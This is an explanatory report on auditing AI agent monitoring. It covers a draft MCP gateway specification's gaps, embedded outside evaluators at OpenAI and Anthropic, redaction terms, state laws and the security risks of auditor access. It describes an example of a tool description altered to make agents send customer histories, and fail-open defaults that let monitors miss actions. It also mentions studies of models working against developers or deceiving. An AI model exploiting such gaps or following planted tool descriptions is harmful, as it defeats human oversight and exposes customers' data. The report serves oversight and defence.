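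### Microsoft's draft gateway specification

Microsoft's draft *MCP Security Gateway* specification (July 2025) describes an "immutable audit trail" of the traffic between agents and MCP servers in its introduction, but its detailed requirements provide less than that.

To sign a message, the sender puts it in an envelope with the time, a one-time value and a signature. By default, the recipient rejects a message more than five minutes old. It also rejects one that repeats an earlier one-time value or has the wrong signature. Someone who copied a refund request could not resend it to get a second refund.

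The signature is an HMAC, a code that the sender and the recipient both calculate with the same secret key. It protects against forgery by outsiders, but the recipient could have produced any of the signatures itself, so an auditor could not use them to settle a dispute between an agent's operator and a gateway's operator. The digital signatures in sign-c avoid this problem because only the signer has the secret key. The draft's text also calls for a separator between the signed fields, but its formula leaves it out, so two products could produce different signatures for the same message.

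The gateway authenticates sessions by issuing each agent a random token that expires after an hour by default. An agent can have ten sessions at once, and starting an eleventh ends the oldest. An operator can cancel a stolen token immediately. A valid token is evidence of which agent opened the session, but not of what code the agent is running. Hostile middleware in the agent's process could copy the token and use it.

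The draft also covers changes to tool descriptions, which the model reads and may treat as instructions. The gateway stores separate hashes of each tool's description and input format. If either hash changes, a security scanner must report a critical threat. However, a separate component that compares lists of tools over time must rate a changed description as "info", the lowest of its three levels.

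Suppose the server for a ticket tool adds a line to the tool's description telling agents to include the customer's full history with every ticket. The scanner would report this change as critical. A company that used the comparison component alone, and set it to send alerts only for critical changes, would not receive one. The scanner's rating is safer, because a new description can change what an agent does even if the tool's inputs stay the same.

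The gateway must record every decision about a tool call, with the time, agent, tool, inputs, outcome and reason. Other software that requests the log receives a read-only copy, but this does not stop someone who controls the gateway from editing the original. The draft does not require a hash chain or signed entries, but it does require gateways to support forwarding each entry to an outside system. A company that turns on forwarding has a second copy to compare with the gateway's.

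When the gateway scans a tool's result, the record has to include the outcome of the scan and the action taken, but not the original text, so an auditor might learn that the gateway removed something from a result but not what it was.

Two of the draft's rules depart from its general requirement to fail closed. If the gateway cannot reach a database of known software flaws, it returns an empty list and logs an error. A program that read only the list would treat this as a result of no known flaws. If the comparison component has no earlier list of a server's tools, it uses the current list as its baseline and reports no changes. A tool that was already malicious would pass the comparison, so the company would depend on the scanner to find it.

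### Outside scrutiny of what monitors miss

A monitor's records are poor evidence of its coverage because they omit the actions it missed. An outsider can compare them with other records, or perform test actions and check whether the monitor reports them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, because many risks depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover all the places where it uses a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

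In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR reported that a test had found gaps in the coverage of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026). OpenAI has since said it patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations whose staff will examine its safety work from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions of much of this work.

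| Assessor | What it will examine | Relevant access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transcripts of earlier training and test runs |
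| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals |

METR's and Apollo Research's projects are the most relevant to monitors. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of the monitors themselves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Goodfire's project is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

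The evaluators have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said they would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention a monitor that keeps failing. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance.

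OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. This arrangement is reasonable for a pilot, but the restriction is serious for an audit of coverage, because an auditor may not know which employee to ask for until someone mentions a system that the company left off its list.

Anthropic gives METR broader access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

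### Publication and redaction

Outside evaluators now have more favourable terms for publishing results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) included extracts from contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the new agreements let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

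Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project in the most detail. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models may be more capable than any the public can use, which would make monitoring them more important. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

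Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR's first report under this arrangement examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could see METR's conclusions but had to rely on its judgment for much of the evidence behind them.

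Reports on monitors would probably lose even more, because details of a monitor's gaps would help anyone who wants to evade it. An auditor could still publish what share of test actions the monitor detected, which parts of the company the test covered, and whether the company had fixed the gaps. Outsiders could then compare one year's audit with the next.

### Legal and voluntary duties

The main duties to submit to audits or report safety problems apply to companies that develop the most advanced models.

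| Source of the duty | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, since January 2026 |
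| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the other two state laws. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed under the accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

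These duties could apply to monitors indirectly. If a developer's published framework relies on monitoring the company's own agents, an auditor would have good reason to test the monitor. But no requirement in the table specifies which actions a monitor must record or who must hold a copy of the log. The accord's minimum standards might cover these points for the companies that signed it, though the pledge is voluntary.

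The duties also don't cover most of the software in an agent's message path. A company that only makes a gateway is not a frontier developer, and neither is a plugin's author or a bank that builds an agent with LangChain. Other rules might apply to the bank's records, but an Illinois audit of the model's developer would not examine the bank's middleware. Customers could write audits of gateways and guardrails into their contracts, but a small company with little bargaining power would probably have to accept whatever evidence the seller provides.

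### Auditors' access as a security risk

Giving outsiders access to a monitor can make it less secure. An attacker could take over an auditor's account, and the auditor's notes may list actions that the monitor misses. Anthropic similarly says that it doesn't publish all its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors. A published description of a gap might also reach the models that the monitor watches, since developers train models on web text.

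Companies reduce these risks by controlling how auditors work. OpenAI's assessors use a secure environment on its premises. For Transluce's project, OpenAI supplies the devices and vets staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

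These precautions are sensible, but they give the audited company considerable power over the audit, since it approves the auditors, supplies their machines and decides what they can open. Transluce's promise to report declined requests is a useful check, because a company that refused access to a monitor's records would have to expect readers to find out. The case for access is also stronger than the objection suggests, because a gap exists whether or not an auditor finds it, and OpenAI could not patch the flaws METR reported until it knew about them.

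Much of the risk depends on what an auditor's account can do. To test a monitor's coverage, an auditor needs to read its logs and send it test actions, preferably on a separate copy of the system. They do not need to change the monitor's settings, publish its software or hold customers' passwords. Broader permissions are dangerous, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, which relied on a credential with far more access than it needed.

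An auditor would need even less access to hold the outside copy of a log's latest hash. The auditor would not need an account or any of the log's contents, and a thief who stole the hashes would learn almost nothing about the company's agents or customers.
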